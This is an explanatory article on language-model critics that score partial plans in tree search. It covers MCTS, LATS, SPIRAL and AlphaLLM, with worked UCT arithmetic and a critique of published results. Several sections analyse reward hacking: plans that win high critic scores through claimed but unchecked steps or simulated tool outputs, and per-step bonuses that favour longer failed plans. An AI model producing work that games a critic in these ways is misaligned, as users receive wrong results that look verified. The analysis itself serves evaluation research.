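# Language-model critics as dense rewards in tree search: judge error and reward hacking

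## What is a language-model critic, and why does tree search use one?

Tree search solves a problem by growing many candidate solutions one step at a time, with most of the effort going to the candidates that look best so far. It has a long history in game-playing programs. Since about 2023, researchers have also run it on top of large language models. The model proposes the next step of a proof, program or plan, and the search algorithm chooses which unfinished attempt to extend. To choose, the algorithm needs a score for each attempt. A Go program can get one by playing the game to its end and seeing who wins. An unfinished plan in ordinary language can rarely be tested this way, so many systems instead use a language model as a *critic*, which scores steps or partial solutions while the search is still running.

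### One task and its tree

Suppose a user asks an assistant program to check Saturday's forecast and book a team lunch in the garden if it will be dry, or in the hall if it will rain. The program has a forecast tool, a booking tool and a "finish" action that ends the plan. *SPIRAL* (Zhang, Ganapavarapu and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar weather-dependent request to motivate its planning system. An agent that writes its plan straight through, without search, can produce a plausible plan that ignores the condition about the weather.

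The root of a search tree is the request before any action has been taken, and each branch adds one possible action. Each node contains the request, the actions so far and whatever the tools returned. One child of the root might hold "asked for the forecast, got rain", and another "booked the garden". Until the program calls "finish", each node is a partial solution, and it is *viable* if the program can still reach a correct finish from there. The forecast node is viable, but the garden node is viable only if the program can cancel the booking or the weather happens to be good.

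Language models make it easy to move between the nodes of such a tree. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, point out that a program can return to any earlier node by pasting the earlier text back into the prompt. This works well when the steps are only text, but it can't undo real-world actions such as paying a deposit. Zhou and colleagues list the need to revert to earlier states among the limits of their method. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by prompting a language model to write plausible tool responses during the search instead of running real tools.

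### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) repeats one cycle until its budget of time or iterations runs out. Świechowski, Godlewski and colleagues (2021), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search*, a survey of the method, divide the cycle into four phases:

1. Selection. Starting at the root, the algorithm moves down through the tree it has built so far, choosing one child at each level, until it reaches the edge of that tree.
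2. Expansion. It adds a new child there. In a language-model system the model writes the new action, say "book the hall for Saturday".
3. Simulation. From the new node the classical algorithm takes random actions until the task ends, and reads off the reward. Such a run is a playout or rollout.
4. Backpropagation. The algorithm adds the reward to the running total of every node on the path back to the root, and raises each of their visit counts by one.

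The choice in the selection phase usually follows a rule called UCT, short for upper confidence bounds applied to trees. At each level the algorithm takes the child *i* with the highest value of

$$\mathrm{UCT}_i = \frac{v_i}{c_i} + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln c_p}{c_i}}$$

Here *v*ᵢ is the total reward that child *i* has collected, *c*ᵢ is the number of times the search has visited it, *c*ₚ is the number of visits to its parent, ln is the natural logarithm, and *C* is a constant that the designer sets. The left-hand term is the child's average reward so far, and the right-hand term is a bonus that shrinks as the search visits the child more often. A larger *C* makes the search favour rarely visited children over those with high average rewards. Świechowski and colleagues give √2 as the usual value to try first when rewards lie between 0 and 1, while Zhang and colleagues use 1.5.

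Some made-up numbers for the lunch example show how the rule works. After ten visits to the root, the forecast branch has seven visits and an average of 0.6, while the garden branch has three visits and an average of 0.4. With *C* at √2, the forecast branch scores about 0.60 + 0.81 = 1.41 and the garden branch about 0.40 + 1.24 = 1.64, so the search visits the garden branch even though its average is lower. If two more visits there return 0.4 each, the garden branch's bonus falls enough that the search chooses the forecast branch next.

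The rule comes from *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* (2006), in which Kocsis and Szepesvári treated the choice at each node as a gambler's choice among slot machines with unknown payouts. For problems with a limited number of steps and rewards between 0 and 1, they proved that the probability of choosing the wrong first action approaches zero as the search runs longer. An action is "wrong" here if it is worse according to the reward the search receives, so when a language model supplies that reward, the theorem does not guarantee that the search will find the action that is actually best.

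Later papers use different notation for the same rule. *SYMPHONY* (2026), which applies MCTS to language-model agents, uses Q̄(s) for the average return and N(s) for the visit count. *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (2023) uses Q(s,a) for the expected future reward of taking action *a* in state *s*. When the search budget runs out, a common way to choose the answer is to start at the root and take the action with the highest average return at each step.

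### Beam search and best-of-N

Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial solutions at each step and permanently discards the others. Suppose the model offers four opening moves for the lunch: ask for the forecast, book the garden, book the hall, or email the team. A beam of width two extends the two best-scoring moves and drops the rest. If the forecast request comes third, the program can't return to it, whatever later steps reveal. MCTS, by contrast, visits a low-scoring branch less and less often, but Kocsis and Szepesvári show that their rule never stops trying any action.

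In best-of-N, the model writes N complete plans independently, a scorer rates each one, and the system returns the highest-rated plan. This needs no tree, and the scores don't influence how a plan develops because every plan is finished before scoring begins. The method is simple enough to serve as a baseline for the others, and *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) compares it with beam search and MCTS.

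### Why the final outcome is not enough

The most trustworthy signal in all of these methods is the *outcome reward*, which comes from checking a finished attempt. The check can be a unit test for a program, a comparison with the known answer for a mathematics problem, or confirmation of a completed purchase for a shopping task. For the lunch, it is whether the program looked at the forecast and booked the venue that the forecast called for. But this signal is *sparse*. In Zhang and colleagues' formal description of tool-use planning, the reward is zero at every intermediate step and can be nonzero only when the plan ends.

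When all the rewards are zero, every child's average in the selection rule is 0, so the rule picks the child with the largest bonus, which is the one with the fewest visits. The search then rotates through its options without preferring any. Failed endings give the search little help. Suppose one plan asks for the forecast, sees rain and then misspells the name of the hall, while another books the garden without checking the forecast. Both fail and send a zero up the tree, although the first was a single correction away from success. Świechowski and colleagues list sparse rewards among the reasons a problem may be too hard for unmodified MCTS.

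Random playouts were the original answer to this problem. They work tolerably well in board games, because random legal moves take little compute and always lead to a result. Random text doesn't lead to a definite result, and even choosing randomly among valid tools is nearly hopeless. One benchmark that Zhang and colleagues use has 19 types of tool, so a random chain of four calls would match a given sequence of tools about once in 130,000 tries (19⁴ = 130,321), even ignoring whether the arguments are right.

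A designer can have the language model choose the actions in the playout instead of picking them at random. Zhou and colleagues do this. Their simulation phase continues from the selected node, with the model proposing and scoring steps, until it reaches an end state where the environment gives objective feedback. This makes the playout informative, but every step requires model calls. If a plan has six steps left and a model must also imagine what each tool returns, one playout takes twelve calls, and fifty iterations would take six hundred. If no environment can check the result, the system still has no outcome reward at the end.

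A critic replaces the playout with one judgement per node. In the system of Zhang and colleagues, the search adds an action, a model predicts the tool's response, and a critic scores the plan so far. The search immediately passes this score up the tree in place of a playout's result. A reward available at every node is called a *dense* reward, and adding such intermediate rewards to a sparse outcome reward is called *reward shaping*. In the lunch task, the forecast branch can earn credit before anyone books anything.

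### Prompted judges and process reward models

The word "critic" can mean two different things. One kind is a *prompted judge*, a general language model that is instructed to score or compare work but has not been trained for that particular job. Zhang and colleagues use one. They give it the user's request and the plan so far, and ask whether the plan is coherent, making progress and likely to succeed. The model must reply with a single line containing a score from 0.0 to 1.0 and a brief justification. The same underlying model also proposes the actions and imitates the tools. Zhou and colleagues also use a prompted judge, which reasons about a node and then scores its correctness. They ask for this score after the environment has responded, so a judge in the lunch task would see the word "rain" before rating the garden booking.

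A *process reward model* (PRM), by contrast, learns to score intermediate steps from labelled examples. *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (2026) describes the typical recipe. Developers attach a small prediction layer to a language model, usually a different one from the model that writes the solutions, and train the whole network on solutions whose steps carry a label *y*, 1 for good and 0 for bad. If *h* is the question together with the steps so far, and R(h) is the model's score between 0 and 1, training minimises the standard cross-entropy loss, summed over all labelled steps:

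$$-\sum \left[\, y \log R(h) + (1-y)\log\bigl(1-R(h)\bigr) \right]$$

The loss is large when the model gives a high score to a bad step or a low score to a good one. After training, the developers freeze the network, and the search uses it to score steps on questions that were not in the training data.

According to *BPP-Search* (2024), early PRMs relied on people to label each step by hand. Later methods run many continuations, or playouts, from a step and score the step by how they turn out. This removes the need for annotators but takes a great deal of computing. Developers run these playouts during training instead of during each search.

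Studies of mathematical reasoning tend to use PRMs, while tool-using agents like those above use prompted judges, and a finding about one kind of critic may not hold for the other. Both differ from an outcome reward model, which is trained to score only finished solutions. An outcome reward model is applied at the same point as an outcome reward, but its score is a prediction and can be wrong where a unit test with good coverage would not be.

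### A good step and a good position

A score can measure how good a step was or how promising the resulting partial solution is, and the two are easy to confuse. *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, a survey by Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), uses separate symbols for the reward of a single step and the *value* of a partial solution, which is the likelihood of reaching a correct solution from it.

In the lunch example, a step can be wrong while the value of continuing after it is high, or correct while that value is low. If the program asks for Friday's forecast by mistake, the step is bad, but the value of continuing remains high because the program can ask again. If it books the garden with a non-refundable deposit, the booking call may be correctly formed, but the value of continuing is close to zero if Saturday is rainy. A critic that checks steps one by one would score the garden booking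 higher than the mistaken forecast request.

MCTS estimates a node's value by averaging the results of many playouts from it. A critic that replaces the playouts should estimate the same quantity, and *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* accordingly treats a PRM's score as an estimate of a state's value. Whether the training supports that reading depends on the labels. Human labels of correct steps train the model to judge the step itself, while labels derived from many continuations train it to estimate value. That value is specific to the model that wrote the continuations, since a stronger model may succeed with a plan that a weaker one cannot complete. A prompted judge's score can be even harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues, for example, prompt theirs for a single number that covers both coherence and likely success.

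### Rewards that change no weights

The word "reward" comes from reinforcement learning, where it does a different job. There, a reward adjusts the model's weights, so that the model behaves differently on later problems too. In the searches described here, the weights of both the writing model and the critic stay fixed. The score affects only which branch of the current tree gets more attention, and its influence ends when the search does. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*, write the problem that such a search tries to solve as

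$$p^{*} = \arg\max_{p \,\in\, \mathcal{A}(\pi,\,Q,\,\mathcal{C})} V(p)$$

where *p* is a chain of reasoning or a plan, V(p) is its evaluation, and 𝒜(π, Q, 𝒞) is the set of chains that the search algorithm can reach on problem *Q* with a fixed model π and a computing budget 𝒞. A search can therefore pick only from what the model already produces within the budget. The boundary is not watertight, because developers sometimes train a model on the best solutions that a search has found. A mistake in the scoring can then outlast the search and end up in the weights.

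### The critic's score and task success

If the evaluation V in that formula is a critic, the search looks for the plan that the critic rates highest. The formula does not include *task success*, which is whether the finished work meets the real goal, such as getting the team its lunch indoors when it rains, measured without the critic's help. The critic's ratings and task success can agree closely, and critic-guided search rests on the hope that they do. But a critic can misjudge unfinished work, and a search that compares many candidates by their scores will tend to find the ones it misjudges.

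*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026), a paper on process reward models, uses "over-optimization" and "reward hacking" together for cases where improving an imperfect objective fails to improve the true one. It is useful to separate the two terms. *Over-optimization* describes how the critic's score and task success relate when the system selects so hard for the score that it keeps rising while task success levels off or falls. *Reward hacking* means that a particular piece of work got its score through features that do not serve the task.

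Suppose the critic in the lunch task gives extra credit to plans that contain the sentence "I have confirmed the weather". Among fifty candidates, one may include that sentence without calling the forecast tool. If it scores highest, the system returns it and books the garden. Reward hacking in this sense only requires a critic with a weakness and enough candidates for one of them to trigger it, so it can happen without any learning or intention to deceive.

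## How are critic scores combined with task outcomes?

A tree search that uses a critic can also use an outcome reward, if one is available. Some systems leave out the outcome reward and compare branches by the critic's score alone. Others use the critic to guide the search until the program can check a finished attempt, and the result of that check then takes precedence over the critic's score. This choice determines how long a critic's mistake can affect the search.

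### The critic's score in place of the outcome

The simplest design sets the value of a node equal to the critic's score:

$$V(s) = \mathrm{LM}(s)$$

Here *s* is the request together with the steps so far, and LM(s) is the score a language model gives it. Tree of Thoughts, a prompting method from 2023, works this way with a prompted judge. Zhou and colleagues describe it as asking the model to evaluate each partial solution, then running an ordinary breadth-first or depth-first search. The breadth-first version resembles beam search, and the depth-first version follows one line of thought and abandons branches with low scores. Neither version passes results back up the tree, so if the judge gives the forecast request in the lunch task a low score, later results cannot raise it.

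*Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (RAP) uses MCTS instead. The language model proposes an action and predicts the state that follows, and the search averages the rewards of these predicted futures into Q(s,a), so later steps can correct an early misjudgement. But the predictions come from the same model, and Zhou and colleagues object that both RAP and Tree of Thoughts rely entirely on the model's internal knowledge. In the lunch task, if the model wrongly represents the garden as having a roof, it may propose the garden, predict a dry lunch and rate the plan highly, and no real tool response will contradict it.

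### Scores that outcomes later replace

The system that Zhou and colleagues built, LATS, gives each new node a value made of two parts:

$$V(s) = \lambda\,\mathrm{LM}(s) + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{SC}(s)$$

LM(s) is the prompted judge's score. SC(s) is a self-consistency score, which is higher for actions that the model repeatedly proposes from the same state. If the model samples five opening moves for the lunch and four of them ask for the forecast, asking for the forecast gets the higher self-consistency score. The formula is a weighted blend of the two scores, and the designer sets λ, the weight on the judge. Both scores come from the language model, so a mistake that the model makes often will get a high self-consistency score.

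The outcome comes in afterwards. When an attempt ends, the environment returns a reward *r*, and LATS updates every node on the path. Zhou and colleagues give the standard update as

$$V(s) = \frac{V_{\text{old}}(s)\,(N(s)-1) + r}{N(s)}$$

where N(s) is the number of visits to the node, including the current one. On the first visit N(s) is 1, so the formula multiplies the old value by zero and the outcome replaces the critic's score completely. Read this way, the critic affects which new nodes the search tries first, and after that only outcomes count. If a program instead treats the critic's evaluation as a visit of its own, the score keeps half the weight after one outcome and one eleventh after ten. In both versions, a node that the search visits often ends up with a value that depends mostly on *r*.

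The reliability of that value depends on the source of *r*, which varies by benchmark in Zhou and colleagues' experiments. On HotPotQA, where questions require facts from two or more Wikipedia passages, the environment checks each answer and the search stops at the first correct one. With GPT-3.5, 100 questions and up to 50 attempts at each, LATS answered 63% correctly. Without the judge's score it answered 37%, about the same as the 38% from sampling 50 independent attempts without a search tree.

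That large effect shows that a prompted judge can steer a search towards correct answers. Because an oracle stops the search at the first correct answer, the judge can't make its worst possible mistake, which is to cause the system to return a wrong answer after finding a right one. Without an oracle, as with a new question, the judge would have to help choose the answer as well as find it.

For programming problems, LATS has the language model write four tests per problem. It treats every action as a complete program, uses the share of tests passed as the reward, and submits the highest-valued program to the benchmark's real tests. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, GPT-3.5 had a success rate of 83.8% with LATS and 56.9% with ReAct, which alternates reasoning and actions without a tree. Running a program gives a more objective result than asking for an opinion about it, but a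 model that misunderstands the problem can repeat the mistake in its tests. In the lunch task, for example, a test that checks only whether a booking exists would accept the garden booking despite the rain.

Environments can give partial credit too. WebShop, a simulated online shop, scores a purchase by the share of requested attributes that the product has. LATS raised the average score to 75.9, from 64.2 for Reflexion, which has the model write comments on its failed attempts and try again. The share of purchases that met every condition rose much less, from 35% to 38%.

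### Critics that revise a failed attempt

A critic can also respond to a failure in words. When an attempt in LATS fails, the model reads the attempt and its reward, summarizes what went wrong, and suggests an alternative. The program stores these comments and includes them in later prompts, both for the model that proposes actions and for the judge. They change which steps the model proposes and how the judge scores them, but add no number to the tree themselves. Removing the comments lowered the HotPotQA result from 63% to 58%, or five questions out of 100. The comments helped less on WebShop, where Zhou and colleagues found that they were often too generic to be useful.

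*RethinkMCTS* (2024), a system for writing code, rewrites the faulty step, using both test results and the model's evaluation of its own work. Rewriting suits attempts that are nearly right. In the lunch plan that misspells the name of the hall, a rewrite can correct the spelling and keep the rest, whereas a lower score only sends the search elsewhere. But the critic has to identify the step that caused the failure, which is harder than detecting a failure.

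### Several trained critics in one sum

The systems above use prompted judges. Tian, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Self-Improvement of LLMs via Imagination, Searching, and Criticizing*, describe a mathematics system called AlphaLLM that adds the scores of three trained critics:

$$\mathrm{score}(s) = \beta_{1}\,v(s) + \beta_{2}\,\mathrm{PRM}(s) + \beta_{3}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_{\text{fast}}(s)}\bigl[\mathrm{ORM}(\tau)\bigr]$$

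The value function *v* predicts whether a solution at state *s* will end in a correct answer. The PRM scores the latest step. For the third term, a smaller and faster model, π_fast, completes the solution from *s* several times (four in the main experiments), and an outcome reward model, ORM, scores each completed solution τ. 𝔼 is the average of these scores.

The third term concerns finished solutions, but it is still a prediction. The known answers were used earlier, in training, when Tian and colleagues generated 50 solutions to each training question, labelled each one by whether its final answer was correct, and used those labels for all three critics. The PRM is instructed to judge whether the last step is correct, but its training labels count a step as good when the estimated chance of finishing correctly is above a threshold. So the PRM learns something close to what the value function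 learns, from the same data. The three critics are therefore less independent than you would expect from their names, and a solution that misleads one of them may well mislead the others.

All three weights β are set to 1.0, so a critic whose scores range from 0.1 to 0.9 changes the ranking of nodes more than one whose scores stay between 0.6 and 0.7. The equal weights also don't adjust for differences in reliability. On GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems, 82% of the value function's positive judgements were right, compared with 62% of the PRM's. The PRM identified more of the good cases, 90% compared with 79%, but its average gap between predicted and actual success rates was 0.375, while the value function's was 0.032. Tian and colleagues argue that these different strengths make the sum better than any single critic.

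Tian and colleagues' ablations, experiments that add or remove one component at a time, support this only weakly. Search guided by the value function alone solved 84.9% of GSM8K. Adding the PRM raised this to 85.9%, and adding the outcome reward model with its fast continuations raised it to 86.5%. The paper reports no error bars, so gains of about one point are hard to interpret. Letting the outcome reward model use a Python algebra tool in its checks made more difference, raising accuracy on MATH, a harder set of competition problems, from 38.8% to 44.1%.

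The same outcome reward model can also work without a tree, scoring only finished solutions. When Tian and colleagues sampled 50 complete solutions per problem and returned the highest-rated one, GSM8K accuracy reached 87.7%, compared with 57.8% for a single solution. The full tree search reached 88.9% with about the same number of generated steps, so scoring only finished solutions gave nearly all of the improvement on this benchmark. The tree helped more on MATH, where it reached 48.7% with fewer generated steps, compared with 42.0% for scoring only finished solutions.

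AlphaLLM then trains its writing model on the solutions that the critics rate highest, after the outcome reward model has filtered them. After two rounds of this training on GSM8K, the model solved 73.7% of the problems without search, compared with 69.3% for the same base model trained on human-written solutions.

### SPIRAL's reward

SPIRAL, a planning system by Zhang and colleagues, also blends two numbers and passes the result up the tree after every new step. The same language model proposes tool calls as planner, makes up the tools' responses as simulator, and scores the plan as critic, so the critic is scoring text that the same model has just written. The planner runs at a temperature of 0.1, which adds a little randomness, while the simulator and critic run at zero so that their replies stay the same from one call to the next.

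The reward for a new node is

$$R_t = \alpha\,R_{\text{base}}(a_t) + (1-\alpha)\,\rho_{\text{ref}}$$

where *a*ₜ is the action, ρ_ref is the critic's score from 0 to 1, and α sets the balance between the two terms. Zhang and colleagues set α to 0.5. They describe R_base as a heuristic for the validity of the action but give no rule or values for it. As written, it depends only on the action. It could reward a booking call for having the right form, but it could not tell whether the program had checked the weather first.

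A worked iteration shows how much the critic can change. Suppose the root of the lunch tree has two children. Child A asks for the forecast and has collected a total reward of 1.5 over two visits. Child B books the hall immediately and has collected 0.6 over one visit. The root has three visits and the exploration constant *C* is 1.5, as in SPIRAL. The selection rule gives

$$\mathrm{UCT}_A = \frac{1.5}{2} + 1.5\sqrt{\frac{\ln 3}{2}} \approx 0.75 + 1.11 = 1.86$$

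$$\mathrm{UCT}_B = \frac{0.6}{1} + 1.5\sqrt{\frac{\ln 3}{1}} \approx 0.60 + 1.57 = 2.17$$

The search selects B because B has fewer visits and therefore a larger bonus. The planner adds a step below B, perhaps an email telling the team where to go. The simulator writes that the email arrived, and the critic scores the plan. Suppose the action is valid and R_base is 1.

If the critic gives 0.3, the reward is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65. B's total rises to 1.25 over two visits, an average of 0.625. The root now has four visits, and A and B have two each, so both get the same bonus of about 1.25. A scores 2.00 and B scores 1.87, so the next visit goes to A. If the critic gives 0.9 instead, the reward is 0.95 and B's average becomes 0.775. B then scores 2.02, so the next visit goes to B. The two children tie if the critic gives exactly 0.8. A single critic score for a simulated email can therefore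 determine whether the search next visits the branch that checks the weather.

The example also shows something about α. If every action is valid and R_base is always 1, the reward can never fall below 0.5, and the critic's opinion moves it only between 0.5 and 1. Writing ρ̄ for a child's average critic score, its value in the selection rule becomes

$$0.5 + 0.5\,\bar\rho + 1.5\sqrt{\frac{\ln c_p}{c_i}} \;=\; 0.5 + 0.5\left(\bar\rho + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln c_p}{c_i}}\right)$$

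The constants outside the brackets are the same for every child, so they don't affect the choice. The search therefore behaves as if it used the critic's score alone with an exploration constant of 3 instead of 1.5. The validity term distinguishes plans only when some actions are invalid. Otherwise, it only makes the search more exploratory. Whether a blend like this can change which plan wins depends on how the rewards add up along a plan.

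### No check on the finished plan

SPIRAL's search never computes the sparse outcome reward in Zhang and colleagues' formal description of the problem. No step of its pseudocode runs a real tool or compares the plan with a reference answer. In discussing SPIRAL's failures, Zhang and colleagues note that neither the simulator nor the critic has access to the correct specification.

The pseudocode's only special treatment of endings is a fixed reward, R_terminal, which it backpropagates when selection reaches a finished plan or the maximum depth. A comment describes this as a low value for dead ends, but the condition covers every finished plan, including correct ones. A correct lunch plan would therefore receive the critic's score once, when the planner adds the "finish" action, and a low reward each time the search returned to it. This may be a reasonable way to push the search towards untried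 plans, but the reward doesn't depend on whether the plan succeeded.

The pseudocode also doesn't explain how a node gets more than one child. It moves down the tree until it reaches a leaf and then adds one child there. If "leaf" means a node without children, as it usually does, the root stops being a leaf after the first iteration and can never receive a second child, so the tree would grow as a single chain. The paper's diagrams and failure analysis describe a tree with many branches, so the program that produced the results must use some other rule. The paper gives neither that rule nor the value of R_terminal, so anyone reproducing the search would have to take both from the code.

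### Results against single-pass planning

Zhang and colleagues tested SPIRAL on two parts of TaskBench, a benchmark of requests that require one or more tools. DailyLifeAPIs covers errands such as booking and shopping, and HuggingFace covers chains of machine-learning tools. They ran five trials with different random samples of 121 and 500 tasks. The baseline was chain-of-thought prompting with one, three or five samples, where the model reasons through the plan in a single pass. The table shows the average percentage of tasks solved, using the best of the three baseline settings in each case.

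| Model | DailyLifeAPIs, baseline | DailyLifeAPIs, SPIRAL | HuggingFace, baseline | HuggingFace, SPIRAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 68.83 | 91.24 | 79.34 | 96.84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.88 | 98.35 | 93.75 | 97.44 |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 60.60 | 83.31 | 77.09 | 93.04 |
| Phi 4 14B | 86.45 | 91.57 | 93.71 | 95.48 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 89.70 | 97.69 | 88.47 | 97.08 |

SPIRAL did better in all ten comparisons, and by more than 20 points where the baseline was weakest. This is the paper's fairest test of whether the search helps overall, because it covers every sampled task, so spoiling a plan the baseline got right would lower SPIRAL's score. One sign of this is that SPIRAL solved 96.67% of single-step HuggingFace tasks with Phi 4 while the baseline solved 97.49%, though the difference is within the noise.

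For Qwen on HuggingFace, Zhang and colleagues report 97.73% on simple tasks and 98.52% on complex ones, but 97.08% overall. At least one of these numbers looks wrong, because the overall figure should lie between the other two if it covers the same tasks. The error is too small to affect the comparison.

### How much of the gain comes from the critic

The "uniform rewards" ablation of SPIRAL gives every valid plan the same reward, so the critic's score no longer distinguishes one from another. Other ablations remove the simulator or the specialised planner prompt. "Plain MCTS" is a standard search with a general prompt. The last row repeats the single-sample baseline from the main experiment.

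| Version | Llama 3.3, DailyLifeAPIs | Llama 3.3, HuggingFace | Llama 4, DailyLifeAPIs | Llama 4, HuggingFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SPIRAL | 98.35 | 97.44 | 83.30 | 93.04 |
| Uniform rewards | 88.27 | 89.12 | 79.01 | 74.44 |
| No simulator | 92.89 | 69.48 | 80.99 | 55.28 |
| No planner prompt | 94.71 | 87.48 | 81.82 | 91.08 |
| Plain MCTS, 15 iterations | 87.60 | 89.68 | 79.84 | 73.80 |
| Plain MCTS, 30 iterations | 87.11 | 89.12 | 79.83 | 73.64 |
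| Plain MCTS, 50 iterations | 86.28 | 89.44 | 80.16 | 73.44 |
| Single pass, no search | 94.87 | 92.48 | 57.95 | 76.43 |

Removing the critic's scores from SPIRAL lowers Llama 3.3's results by about ten points on DailyLifeAPIs and eight on HuggingFace. SPIRAL then performs roughly as well as plain MCTS, even though it keeps its planner and simulator. This suggests that the critic's scores contain information about which plans are better.

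The last row strengthens the case. With Llama 3.3, plain MCTS scored about seven to nine points lower than a single pass without search on DailyLifeAPIs, and about three points lower on HuggingFace. It also did worse than a single pass with Llama 4 on HuggingFace. An unguided search explores alternatives but has no good way to recognise which plan to keep. Raising the budget from 15 to 50 iterations didn't solve this, as plain MCTS scores stayed within about one and a half points in every column.

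Removing the simulator reduced performance most on HuggingFace, where accuracy with Llama 3.3 fell to 69.48%. In many of these tasks, one tool's output becomes the next tool's input. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, the user wants a text file turned into speech, the audio enhanced, the speech transcribed and the transcript translated. Without an invented filename for the first audio file, the planner has nothing to pass to the second tool. Performance fell much less on DailyLifeAPIs, where many requests are lists of unrelated errands.

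The comparison with uniform rewards is limited because uniform rewards contain no information, so almost any sensible signal might beat them. Zhang and colleagues did not test a rule that counts how many parts of the request the plan has covered, or a reward for passing checkable milestones. The experiment therefore shows that the critic is better than uniform rewards, but not that a language model's judgement is needed.

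They tested α only at 0, 0.5 and 1. They report that both extremes did significantly worse than the even blend, but they give no figures and ran no formal statistical tests. They conclude that the validity heuristic and the critic work well together. The result at α = 0, where the critic acts alone, could also be due to reduced exploration. Moving α from 0.5 to 0 doubles the range of the critic's contribution, which makes the search less exploratory unless the designer adjusts *C*. Without figures, three settings aren't enough to separate the two explanations or to show whether 0.3 or 0.7 would have done better than 0.5.

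### The comparison with LATS

The main comparison with other search methods uses a different procedure. Zhang and colleagues first ran single-pass planning on every task, used the known answers to identify the tasks it failed, and gave only those tasks to SPIRAL, LATS and the other methods. With Llama 4 on DailyLifeAPIs, they report 83.61% for SPIRAL and 67.39% for LATS. Every figure in this comparison is higher than the single-pass baseline's accuracy, which was 57.95% in this case. This suggests the figures include the tasks the baseline solved as well as those each method solved afterward. If so, SPIRAL solved about 61% of the tasks the baseline failed, and LATS about 22%.

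In this procedure, a search cannot spoil a correct plan because it only receives tasks that the baseline failed. A user without the answers could not filter tasks this way, and would have to run the search on every task or trust a critic to decide which plans need more work. The procedure can show which method repairs failures best, but it gives little evidence about which method to run on all requests.

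LATS also ran for 25 iterations with two candidates per state, while SPIRAL ran for 50 iterations. The published settings don't show what final reward LATS received. LATS depends on an environment that reports success or failure, so if it had no such report, it ran in this comparison without its main source of correction.

The results also vary a good deal between samples. With Llama 4 on HuggingFace, SPIRAL scored 92.18% in the comparison with LATS, with a standard deviation of 5.98 points over five runs, and 88.46% in a separate comparison with Tree of Thoughts, with a standard deviation of 10.03 points. SPIRAL's lead over LATS on DailyLifeAPIs is large enough that variation of this size would not erase it, but its lead on HuggingFace, 92.18% against 85.67%, is less certain.

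### What the critic approved

Zhang and colleagues also examined 20 failed plans that SPIRAL produced with Llama 3.3, three from DailyLifeAPIs and 17 from HuggingFace. Seven used the wrong tool or type of model, six put the steps in the wrong order, four had wrong arguments, and three ended too early. In one case, the user asked to play "example.mp4" and the planner wrote "movie.mp4". A real media player would have reported a missing file, but the simulator reported successful playback, and the critic gave the plan a high score.

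Another user asked for eight errands, beginning with installing Photoshop. SPIRAL installed Photoshop and stopped. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the search budget, because 50 iterations spread over eight possible first moves allow only about six visits to each. But the critic had also given the one-errand plan a moderately positive score, and the search returned it as the best plan it had found. Scoring by the number of errands completed would have given it one out of eight.

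The evaluation also marked some plans as successes even though they didn't follow the user's request. One user asked for the colour of a car in a picture and named the tool to use, Visual Question Answering. SPIRAL used Object Detection instead and answered "red", but this colour came from a simulated response, as no tool had analysed the picture. LATS used both tools. The evaluation marked SPIRAL's plan as a success and LATS's as a failure. In another case, the user wanted a table classified and then the objects in the image detected "as well". SPIRAL did only the first part and passed, while plain MCTS did both parts in the wrong order and failed. Zhang and colleagues say the critic correctly judged the second part unnecessary, but the user had asked for it.

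The source of these verdicts matters because an evaluation that favours short, tidy plans would reward the same habits as a critic that favours them. The main text defines success only as the percentage of tasks correctly solved. An appendix mentions a prompt for the final success-rate evaluation but does not print it, which suggests that a language model gave the verdicts. If so, that model may have missed some of the same errors as the critic. Comparing the critic's scores with an independent check of the same plans would test for this, but neither the main text nor the appendices contain such a comparison.

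## When does adding critic scores change which plan wins?

Suppose a search has finished two plans for the team lunch. The correct one has an outcome reward of 1, but the critic dislikes it and gives it 0.4. The failed one has an outcome reward of 0 and a critic score of 0.9. If the system ranks plans by a blend, with weight *w* on the outcome and 1 − *w* on the critic, the two plans get

$$\text{correct: } w + 0.4(1-w) \qquad\qquad \text{failed: } 0.9(1-w)$$

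The correct plan wins only if *w* is greater than 0.5(1 − *w*), so *w* must exceed 1/3. With *w* at 0.2, the failed plan wins 0.72 to 0.52.

### How much weight the outcome needs

Let *g* be the critic's gap, the amount by which it scores the failed plan above the correct one. The correct plan wins when

$$\frac{w}{1-w} > g$$

If critic scores lie between 0 and 1, two plans' scores can differ by at most 1, so any weight above 1/2 on correctness keeps a correct plan ahead of an incorrect one, whatever mistakes the critic makes.

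This protection depends on the outcomes differing by a full point. If they differ by only *d*, the right-hand side becomes *g*/*d*. A program that passes four tests out of four scores 0.25 higher than one that passes three, so with a critic gap of 0.5 the outcome needs a weight above 2/3. Averaging outcomes inside a tree shrinks the difference further. If one plan in ten succeeds in one branch and none succeeds in another, *d* is 0.1, and the same critic gap requires a weight above 5/6. SPIRAL's even blend offers no such protection, because the half that doesn't come from the critic scores the validity of an action, and a correct plan and a failed one can be equally valid.

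### Bonuses that add up

In a blend, each plan gets one critic score. Some designs instead add a bonus for every step, so the critic's total contribution has no upper limit. With a bonus of 0.4 per step, a failed five-step plan scores 5 × 0.4 = 2.0, while a correct one-step plan scores 1 + 0.4 = 1.4. In general, with a bonus of *b* per step, a failed plan beats a correct one when *b* times its number of extra steps is more than 1. That takes three extra steps at 0.4 and 21 at 0.05, but a program that can keep adding harmless steps will eventually add enough even at 0.05.

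*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) examines rewards that language models design for reinforcement learning. It makes the same point about tasks that end, where repeated bonuses can favour longer attempts or delay the finish. Giving the bonus for each milestone only once stops the accumulation, but it can still change which attempt ranks higher.

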